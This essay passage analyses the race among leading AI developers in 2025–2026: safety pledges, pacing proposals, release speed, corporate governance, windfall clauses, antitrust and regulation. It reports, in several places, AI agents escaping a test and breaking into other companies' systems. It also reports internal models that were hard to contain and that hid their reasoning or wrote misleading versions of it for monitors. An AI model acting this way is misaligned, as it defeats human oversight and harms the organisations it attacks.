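The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* uses a different method. A panel of experts grades companies against the panel's own standards, on 35 indicators that include risk assessment, governance and planning for systems much smarter than people. In the edition of December 2025, on a scale where an A is worth about 4 points, the results included:

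| Company | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |

No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence. The institute isn't neutral, because it campaigns for a ban on building superintelligence, but the graders are independent of it. The ranking complicates a simple account of competition, because the three leading companies scored higher than the companies behind them. This may mean that a lead makes it easier to be careful, or only that richer companies can pay for more safety staff and longer reports.

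### Anthropic gives up its promise to stop alone

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy's central promise was that Anthropic would stop developing its models if they outpaced its safety procedures. The company removed that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic explained its reasons in a blog post quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). It said the industry had not reached the consensus on risk that the company had hoped for. If one developer paused and the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. The new version replaces the hard stop with safety roadmaps and regular reports on risk. *Time* reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the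 race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument is respectable, but as the earlier comparison of a careful developer with a worse rival shows, it works only if the careful company has a real chance of finishing first and stays much safer than the others. This was equally true in 2023. Anthropic knew then that it had competitors who might not stop, and it made the promise anyway, presumably because a promise to stop only when stopping is easy would not have impressed anyone. The difference was that the models had since come closer to the point where the promise might apply.

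The policy was meant partly to test rules that governments could later copy, and it could do that without being strictly binding. But it was always a weak restraint on Anthropic itself, because the company could withdraw its own promise. *The Voluntary Brake*, an essay on the new version, compares the company to a pilot with a rival taking off nearby. The pilot may be sincere about the safety checklist, but if nobody outside the cockpit can stop the flight, the decision depends on the pilot's own beliefs.

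### The employees' statement

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a worldwide mechanism to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems, and the company paused part of its training.

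A week later, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which means slowing the use of AI to build better AI. Their reason was that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" that work.

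The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and his counterpart at Meta, Shengjia Zhao, as well as junior staff. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The statement is the most direct evidence that rivalry, and not just enthusiasm, drives the pace. Over a thousand people who know why their companies hurry publicly named it as the cause. It was also a comfortable cause to name, because an executive who blames competition doesn't have to admit that he wants to win, even though he helps create the same pressure for everyone else.

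The signatories asked for very little. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one. A few went further in their personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race "deadly" and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

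OpenAI had already promised in its framework to pause development at a "critical" level of danger until it had better controls. Several outside experts told *Fortune* that the July incident may have crossed that line, and when Nolan wrote, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. The company did pause some work and lock away the research model involved. But it was up to OpenAI to decide whether the promise applied, so outsiders could not tell whether it had kept the promise or merely taken sensible precautions.

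### Amodei's two essays

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". By 12 September he had changed his mind about slowing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though he still did not want to halt training.

He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly building its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The incident at OpenAI had convinced him that a more capable group of agents that was equally out of control could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that current models are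 useful to study, so an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

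Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. This was the step that did not require it to slow down.

Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Their agreement commits them to little, because the expensive parts of the plan begin only when everyone joins. The Business Times noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go in imposing new limits (*Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, 2026).

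Trent, a technology blogger, sees the whole proposal as a commercial defence, because limits on frontier models would protect the companies already building them. A slowdown would suit the leader, but it would also cost the leader sales, and it would give followers time to catch up if the limits applied only to the most advanced models. Trent's objection is a good reason to examine closely how a limit would work, but a proposal that benefits Anthropic can still be right.

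On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which no company could use a significantly better new model to improve the next one. Anthropic would begin alone with 14 days, which he called an experiment. It had also delayed pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a model) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

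Amodei thinks everyone should wait 60 to 90 days but is prepared to wait 14 alone, which suggests that competition shortens each wait by 46 to 76 days. This estimate is crude because a legal limit may reasonably be stricter than a first trial, and he has said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

Olle Häggström was not impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI past the point where anyone could stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days, and six of the longer waits, at 60 to 90 days each, would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström acknowledges that even 84 days is generous, because he assumes no progress while the company waits. The rule covers only the newest model, so researchers can keep working with the previous one.

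Häggström objects mainly on moral grounds. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whether or not others do the same. He therefore supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which Scott Alexander has argued against. Amodei would probably instead dispute that Anthropic is on such a course. He writes that AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

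### Release dates before and after

Any effect of the September declarations is hard to see in the companies' product releases. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks by Artificial Analysis' count. All four came after Hassabis had reportedly agreed that the industry should slow down. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about six weeks after disclosing the July incident, and was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

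The table compares intervals between releases in 2025 and 2026. Where a launch date is uncertain, it gives the longest possible interval.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2: 18 weeks | GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra: at most 11 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro: 34 weeks | Four Gemini 4 models: 7 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5: 27 weeks | Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2: at most 23 weeks |

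The change at Google was less than it appears in the table, because Google also released smaller models between the two listed for 2025. Version numbers are partly marketing, and some of the Gemini 4 models are closer to variants than to new generations. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, was at first available only to selected users. Companies had presumably trained much of what they sold in October before Amodei published anything in September, so decisions about new training runs are better evidence of a change of mind than release dates.

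Companies sometimes release models in response to rivals. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 to excellent reviews, and about two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, telling staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. Both claims can be true. Ten days is too short to build a model, though a company could decide in that time to stop testing one it had already built.

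ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The main cause seems to be the models' help with research. A company could therefore sincerely promise to slow down and still be developing AI faster than the year before.

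### The "race to the top"

Amodei's general answer to the charge that Anthropic makes the race worse is that a successful company with good safety practices pushes the others to improve theirs. He calls this a "race to the top". The idea is that competition for staff, customers and reputation can reward safety, just as competition for sales rewards speed. He stresses that the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

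Amodei's main example of how responsible practices spread between companies is hiring. A researcher with offers from three companies might choose Anthropic because of one such practice. Amodei asks the researcher to tell the other two why. After a few of these conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Safety techniques can spread even more simply, because Anthropic publishes many of them and anyone can copy them.

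This mechanism is plausible, and so few people can build a leading model that their preferences matter. But the evidence is one executive's recollection, without names, counts or cases where nothing happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but sees a flaw in it. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about an issue because they expect Anthropic to like the answer, which would give other companies a false impression of what recruits want.

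The best public example is the safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly hostile critique, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. However, Anthropic can't take all the credit for the frameworks, because the British government had asked companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

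Weaker safety practices can spread in the same way. Anthropic justified its February 2026 decision by pointing to what less careful developers might do, and OpenAI's April 2025 clause was written for the same case. Anthropic defends its place in the race by saying that others follow a good example, but when it explained why it would no longer promise to stop alone, it said that others might carry on. These arguments are in tension, but both could hold if companies copy practices that take only some staff time, such as publishing a safety report, and not those that could lose them the lead, such as pausing. The race to the top would then be real, but it would have the least effect where the danger is greatest.

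Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in front and that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which is the most important objection to it. Every strong Claude model shows Google and OpenAI what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. Nobody has measured how much good Anthropic has done through its example or how much harm it has done through its speed, so it is unclear which is greater.

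He adds in a footnote that the effect still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic could set nearly as good an example from second place, setting an example is a poor reason to be first. Mowshowitz also thinks the "top" is so low that reaching it is not worth inducing others to run both races at once.

### Models held back

The companies have nevertheless held back models they could have sold. The clearest case came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades in widely used software. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first.

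According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei listed this delay, which he put at four months, among several decisions that he said had cost the company money. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, so he was presumably counting from an earlier date. His list also included turning away customers controlled from China.

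Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic had not invented the danger, but by announcing it, the company also told customers and rivals that it was ahead. Ding's model of safety warnings suggests that such a warning can speed up a competitor. Even so, a company that cared only about revenue would probably have found a way to sell the model sooner.

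Companies have also stopped training at times after something went wrong. OpenAI was the first to reveal that it had paused some of its work over agents that attacked outside systems, and Anthropic was the second. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

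The six-week delay to pre-training announced in November was different in that, according to Amodei, no incident had caused it. The company used the time to move people into security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full use of one inside the company. The delay was substantial for a developer whose nearest rival was a few points behind on the Artificial Analysis index, and it is the best evidence so far that a company under competition can slow its own training without an accident forcing it.

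Investors showed no obvious objection. Anthropic had been a public company for eleven days, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. Shares move for many reasons, and one morning is weak evidence, but a founder could not cite this case to show that shareholders would never tolerate a delay.

Outside evaluators also deserve some credit. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and within weeks METR published its finding that Anthropic's development was speeding up. A company interested only in appearances would have chosen an evaluator less likely to publish such a finding. METR can report its findings but not order Anthropic to do anything.

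The American government imposed some of the delays of 2026. It had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn for several weeks under export controls, and it forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These delays are not evidence of restraint by the companies.

Keeping a model inside the company is the most ambiguous evidence. The company gives up sales and protects the public from misuse, but it can still use the model for its own research, which may help it build the next one sooner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, this kind of secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. If the best models never left the laboratory, the public might therefore be safer from hackers while AI development went no slower. The 14-day wait is short, but it does apply to this private use.

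### The criticisms of November

Employees were raising the same problem. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen people told Mills (2026) about debates at the two companies. Both companies have models far more powerful than any they sell, and many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain. Some have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

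Some staff think the problem can be fixed, others want to keep future models for internal use, and others say the companies should stop training new ones. Employees who knew about the dangers also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to the delay in pre-training.

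Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely than others to talk to a reporter, so the report does not establish how many employees hold these views. It does show that the companies had so far withheld the models, so the fear about profits was a prediction about what executives would do later.

The other attack came from outside, when the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the share sale raised more than $81 billion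 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that the statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week.

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports three charges that the centre made against Anthropic. The centre accused the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitment to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

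The first charge describes a real conflict. A company that tells investors its AI will build better AI, while telling the public that this could end in disaster, gives its shareholders a financial interest in a development it considers dangerous. The second charge is also accurate, but the statement is unfair to say that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges. The company announced and explained the February change in a blog post.

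The signatories include Max Tegmark, who wants superintelligence banned, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so their shared objection can't be that Anthropic is going too fast. They share a fear of a company that, in the words of the centre's director Dan Hendrycks, "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The statement is therefore better evidence that people distrust Anthropic than that Anthropic is dangerous. A few signatories also have commercial interests in the field, and Hendrycks has advised Musk's xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

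Amodei spent much of his second essay, published twelve days later, answering charges like these. He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had several times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Assessing that claim, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures outsiders can't easily see.

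### What else could explain this record

The companies weakened promises, released models faster and held a few back while competing hard, but competition was not necessarily the cause. Nobody can observe the same companies without a race, and other changes would have made even a monopolist move faster in 2026 than in 2025. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code at Anthropic. Computing power kept growing, and so did the number of customers asking for better models.

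The changes to promises are easier to interpret than the speed, because OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026 both gave the conduct of other developers as their reason in writing. Rivalry was probably more than an excuse for changes the companies wanted to make anyway, since over a thousand employees also cited it when they asked the government to remove that pressure.

None of this shows whether the companies acted from greed or good intentions. The race models predict that a developer will ask for limits on everyone but refuse to stop alone. A selfish developer would do this to keep its profits without the danger, and a public-spirited one would do it because it fears what would happen if a worse rival won.

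The companies all face the same competition, but in November Google released another model while Anthropic put off its next training run, so the pressure evidently leaves them some choice. However, Google was catching up and Anthropic was in front, so the difference may come from their positions in the race rather than the character of the people in charge.

Amodei has said that the next training run will wait beyond January if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. That commitment will be harder to keep if Google or OpenAI has taken the lead in the meantime, because a further delay would hurt Anthropic far more than the first one did.

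## Charters, trusts and laws: who could stop a developer

If Amodei decides that Anthropic is ready to train its next model, anyone who disagrees will need legal power to stop him. Several people and institutions have some power of this kind over AI companies. The conditions for using it and the results of past attempts show how effective it is.

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter leaves the details to later agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the promise as a response to the danger of a race.

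OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer that meant this would have no enmity towards such a rival, and so no reason to cut safety to beat it. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and nobody outside can enforce the promise. OpenAI has never publicly invoked it, although Anthropic, whose best public model is slightly ahead, would be an obvious candidate for its help.

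OpenAI came closest to acting on its charter's pledge to assist a rival in November 2023, when its board asked Amodei about merging with Anthropic, according to Reuters. He declined. The board had just dismissed Altman and needed a new chief executive, so it was probably trying to get through a crisis more than to honour the charter.

### Five days in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board was very powerful because it ran the nonprofit that controlled the company. Its main duty was to humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

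Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

The employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so they had money at stake. They probably had other reasons too, since many admired Altman and the board had explained itself very badly. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers, and that they fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because they were worried about safety or the speed of development.

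So the board was not trying to stop a dangerous model, but the case shows that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff can take their knowledge to another company within days. A board that halted a profitable model could face the same threat, and the shares are now worth far more.

### What two attorneys general changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have gone to court. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

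The two officials allowed a revised plan in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose, except on questions of safety and security, where they must consider only OpenAI's mission. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. Its safety and security committee can also halt a release that OpenAI's own framework would permit.

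That last power is a real constraint, but the people who hold it are not very independent of the company. At the start, every director of the Foundation also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, so the directors were mostly overseeing their own decisions. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the committee has ever stopped a release.

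The committee also depends on what other people tell it. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The attorneys general changed OpenAI's plans without having to sue. They had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity. They have no comparable power over Google, Meta or Anthropic, which began as ordinary businesses or public benefit corporations.

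### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic divides power between its seven founders and a trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share that lets it elect a majority of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the filing of 26 October that a second special share, held by a company the founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. If the founders can't reach a majority, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

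The public can buy shares but cannot outvote the founders. Anthropic warns investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. By a rough estimate from the numbers in the filing, each owns about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company, worth some $21 billion at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. After the donations, each would still have about $4 billion in shares. Together, the seven would own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

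The pledges therefore weaken the profit motive but not the desire for power, which is the motive that most sharply separates a developer's interests from the public's. A founder who keeps every promise gives up most of the money but none of the control. In the filing, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes, the founders defend this by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Protection from investors removes one source of pressure to hurry, but it also means that investors who became frightened could not make the company slow down.

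The trustees of Anthropic's trust choose their own successors and cannot directly hold Anthropic stock, so they are more independent than OpenAI's overseers. One of the five seats is vacant, and the others are held by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule it.

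The trust has used its power to choose directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, but it has never publicly opposed the founders. For example, it raised no public objection in February 2026 when Anthropic gave up its promise to stop even if other developers continued. The trustees may have objected in private, or they may have agreed with the change.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but that status gives outsiders little power. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue a listed company for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. The threshold is at most $2 million of stock, which a pension fund could easily meet, but people who own no shares cannot sue on this ground even if the company's decisions endanger them.

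The other leading developers have fewer internal checks.

| Company | Who can choose most of the directors | Legal purpose beyond profit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust | Yes |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | No |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | No |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through control of SpaceX | No |

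xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended those talks in 2021. At Meta, a director who wanted to stop Zuckerberg from releasing a model could be out of a job at the next annual election.

### Sharing the prize

Another approach is to make winning less valuable, so that developers have less reason to hurry. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, under which companies promise, before anyone knows who will win, to donate much of any windfall.

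Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. A number d, between 0 and 1, measures how developers feel about the donations. If d is 0, they value donated money as much as their own profits, and if d is 1, it is worth nothing to them. The clause then multiplies their enmity by

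(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

In this example, two developers know each other's capabilities, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster (e = 1), with μ = 1.5. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 52%. The table shows the result if both promise half the prize.

| Value they put on the donations | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| As much as their own profits (d = 0) | 0.50 | 30% |
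| Half as much (d = 0.5) | 0.67 | 38% |
| Nothing (d = 1) | 1.00 | 52% |

In the top row, each developer gets value from half the prize no matter who wins, so it has reason to race only for the other half. Its expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.53 because the prize is much more likely to survive, so developers like these should want to sign.

In the bottom row, a developer who doesn't care about the good causes behaves exactly as before, because the clause halves both what it gains by winning and what it would lose in a disaster. A windfall clause can therefore restrain ambitious people who also want to do good, but not purely selfish ones. Tan's suggestion of paying the loser would work on both.

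Bova and colleagues identify two practical problems. A company that signs alone would be the only one giving up profit, so they suggest a contract that takes effect only when every competitor has signed. Making the promise credible is harder, because a company that had won the race to strong AI might be powerful enough to defy a court.

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. From 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The company removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring, before it had made a profit, and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares and a right to more if the company's value rises enormously. A company that can renegotiate such a promise may do so before there is any windfall to share.

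Anthropic's founders have together promised to donate about 8% of the company, and Anthropic has put another 5% into a public benefit fund. If both developers in the example gave away 13% of the prize and valued the donations fully, the risk would fall only from 52% to 47%.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between American companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that violates it can be fined up to $100 million, and an executive can be imprisoned for up to ten years. If the three leading developers agreed to train new models more slowly, they would limit what they sell, as cartels do. Even OpenAI's charter promise to "stop competing" might cause legal trouble if the company arranged this with a rival.

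Felstead argues that uncertainty about the law may deter useful cooperation even if no court would punish it. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain which kinds of safety coordination they would allow. That December, the federal antitrust agencies instead withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, in place since 2000. Felstead proposes that Congress protect AI safety work as it already protects some joint research, or that the agencies publish new guidance.

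Fear of antitrust law has not stopped every form of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share safety information. No AI company is known to have been prosecuted for cooperating on safety, so an executive who blames antitrust law for the lack of a joint slowdown is citing an untested obstacle. The law also leaves each company free to slow down alone, as Anthropic has done with its 14-day wait.

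A broad exemption from antitrust law would be risky, because companies that could legally agree on a pace of development might choose one to protect their profit margins and call it caution. A government limit on that pace would avoid the antitrust problem, since rivals that obey the same law are not conspiring.

### Laws that already apply

Governments have three main legal powers over the leading American developers.

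| Law | Who can act | What triggers it | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state attorney general | Missing or false safety disclosures, or breaking the company's own published framework | A fine of $1 million per violation |
| The European Union's AI Act | The European Commission | Breach of the duties on powerful general-purpose models sold in the EU | A fine of 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or withdrawal of the model from the EU market |
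| American export controls | The federal government | A judgement that foreign access threatens national security | A ban on supplying the model to foreigners without a licence |

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. Each company writes its own framework, but violating it is against the law. The company may still change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise in February.

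The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework. The state does not appear to have announced a fine in this or any other case.

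The European Commission has much stronger powers. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine providers that break these rules, and a fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, so there has been little time to see how firmly it will act.

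The European rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the market. The Commission has little power over a developer that keeps its best system inside an American laboratory and uses it to build the next one. California asks large developers for regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but gives nobody the power to forbid such use. The law is weakest on these unreleased models, which many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic now worry about most.

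Export controls are the only outside power shown to have taken leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. This is strong evidence that an outside power can stop a developer, but weaker evidence that the public is protected, because Congress wrote these laws to keep technology from foreigners, not to decide whether a model is safe to build.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its text. Each company agrees to have four layers of control:

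1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, whether they behave as intended, and whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks those controls and makes sure that people fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

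The accord is not legally binding. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The text contains no penalty, no deadline and no level of danger at which a company must stop. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies that signed already followed several of the practices.

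The wording on audits is also narrow. The auditors check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a developer with weak controls could pass if they worked as planned. The final report goes to a committee of the board, and at Meta and xAI the chief executive can replace the board.

The signatories don't agree on how much they have done. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept, and Amodei used the same words. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", and Basu describes him as treating the job as finished. The accord's text allows for both views, since it says only that turning these steps into law over time "may make sense".

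Even so, a public promise can have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it might easily make a case against a signatory that advertised independent audits but never held them. The accord could also influence what courts consider reasonable care if someone sues after an accident. Both possibilities are untested, and neither would prevent a training run.

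### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a general safety law for advanced AI. In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models, and that July the White House declared that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A legislative framework that the White House proposed in 2026 would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. If Congress adopted it without adding federal safety rules, it could override California's law without replacing it.

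Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic answered that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

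The court test would be hard to meet. To stop a model, a government would need convincing evidence of an imminent disaster, and most of that evidence would be inside the company. But an official who could ban a model without going to court could use that power to punish a company for other reasons. Anthropic had grounds to fear this, because earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

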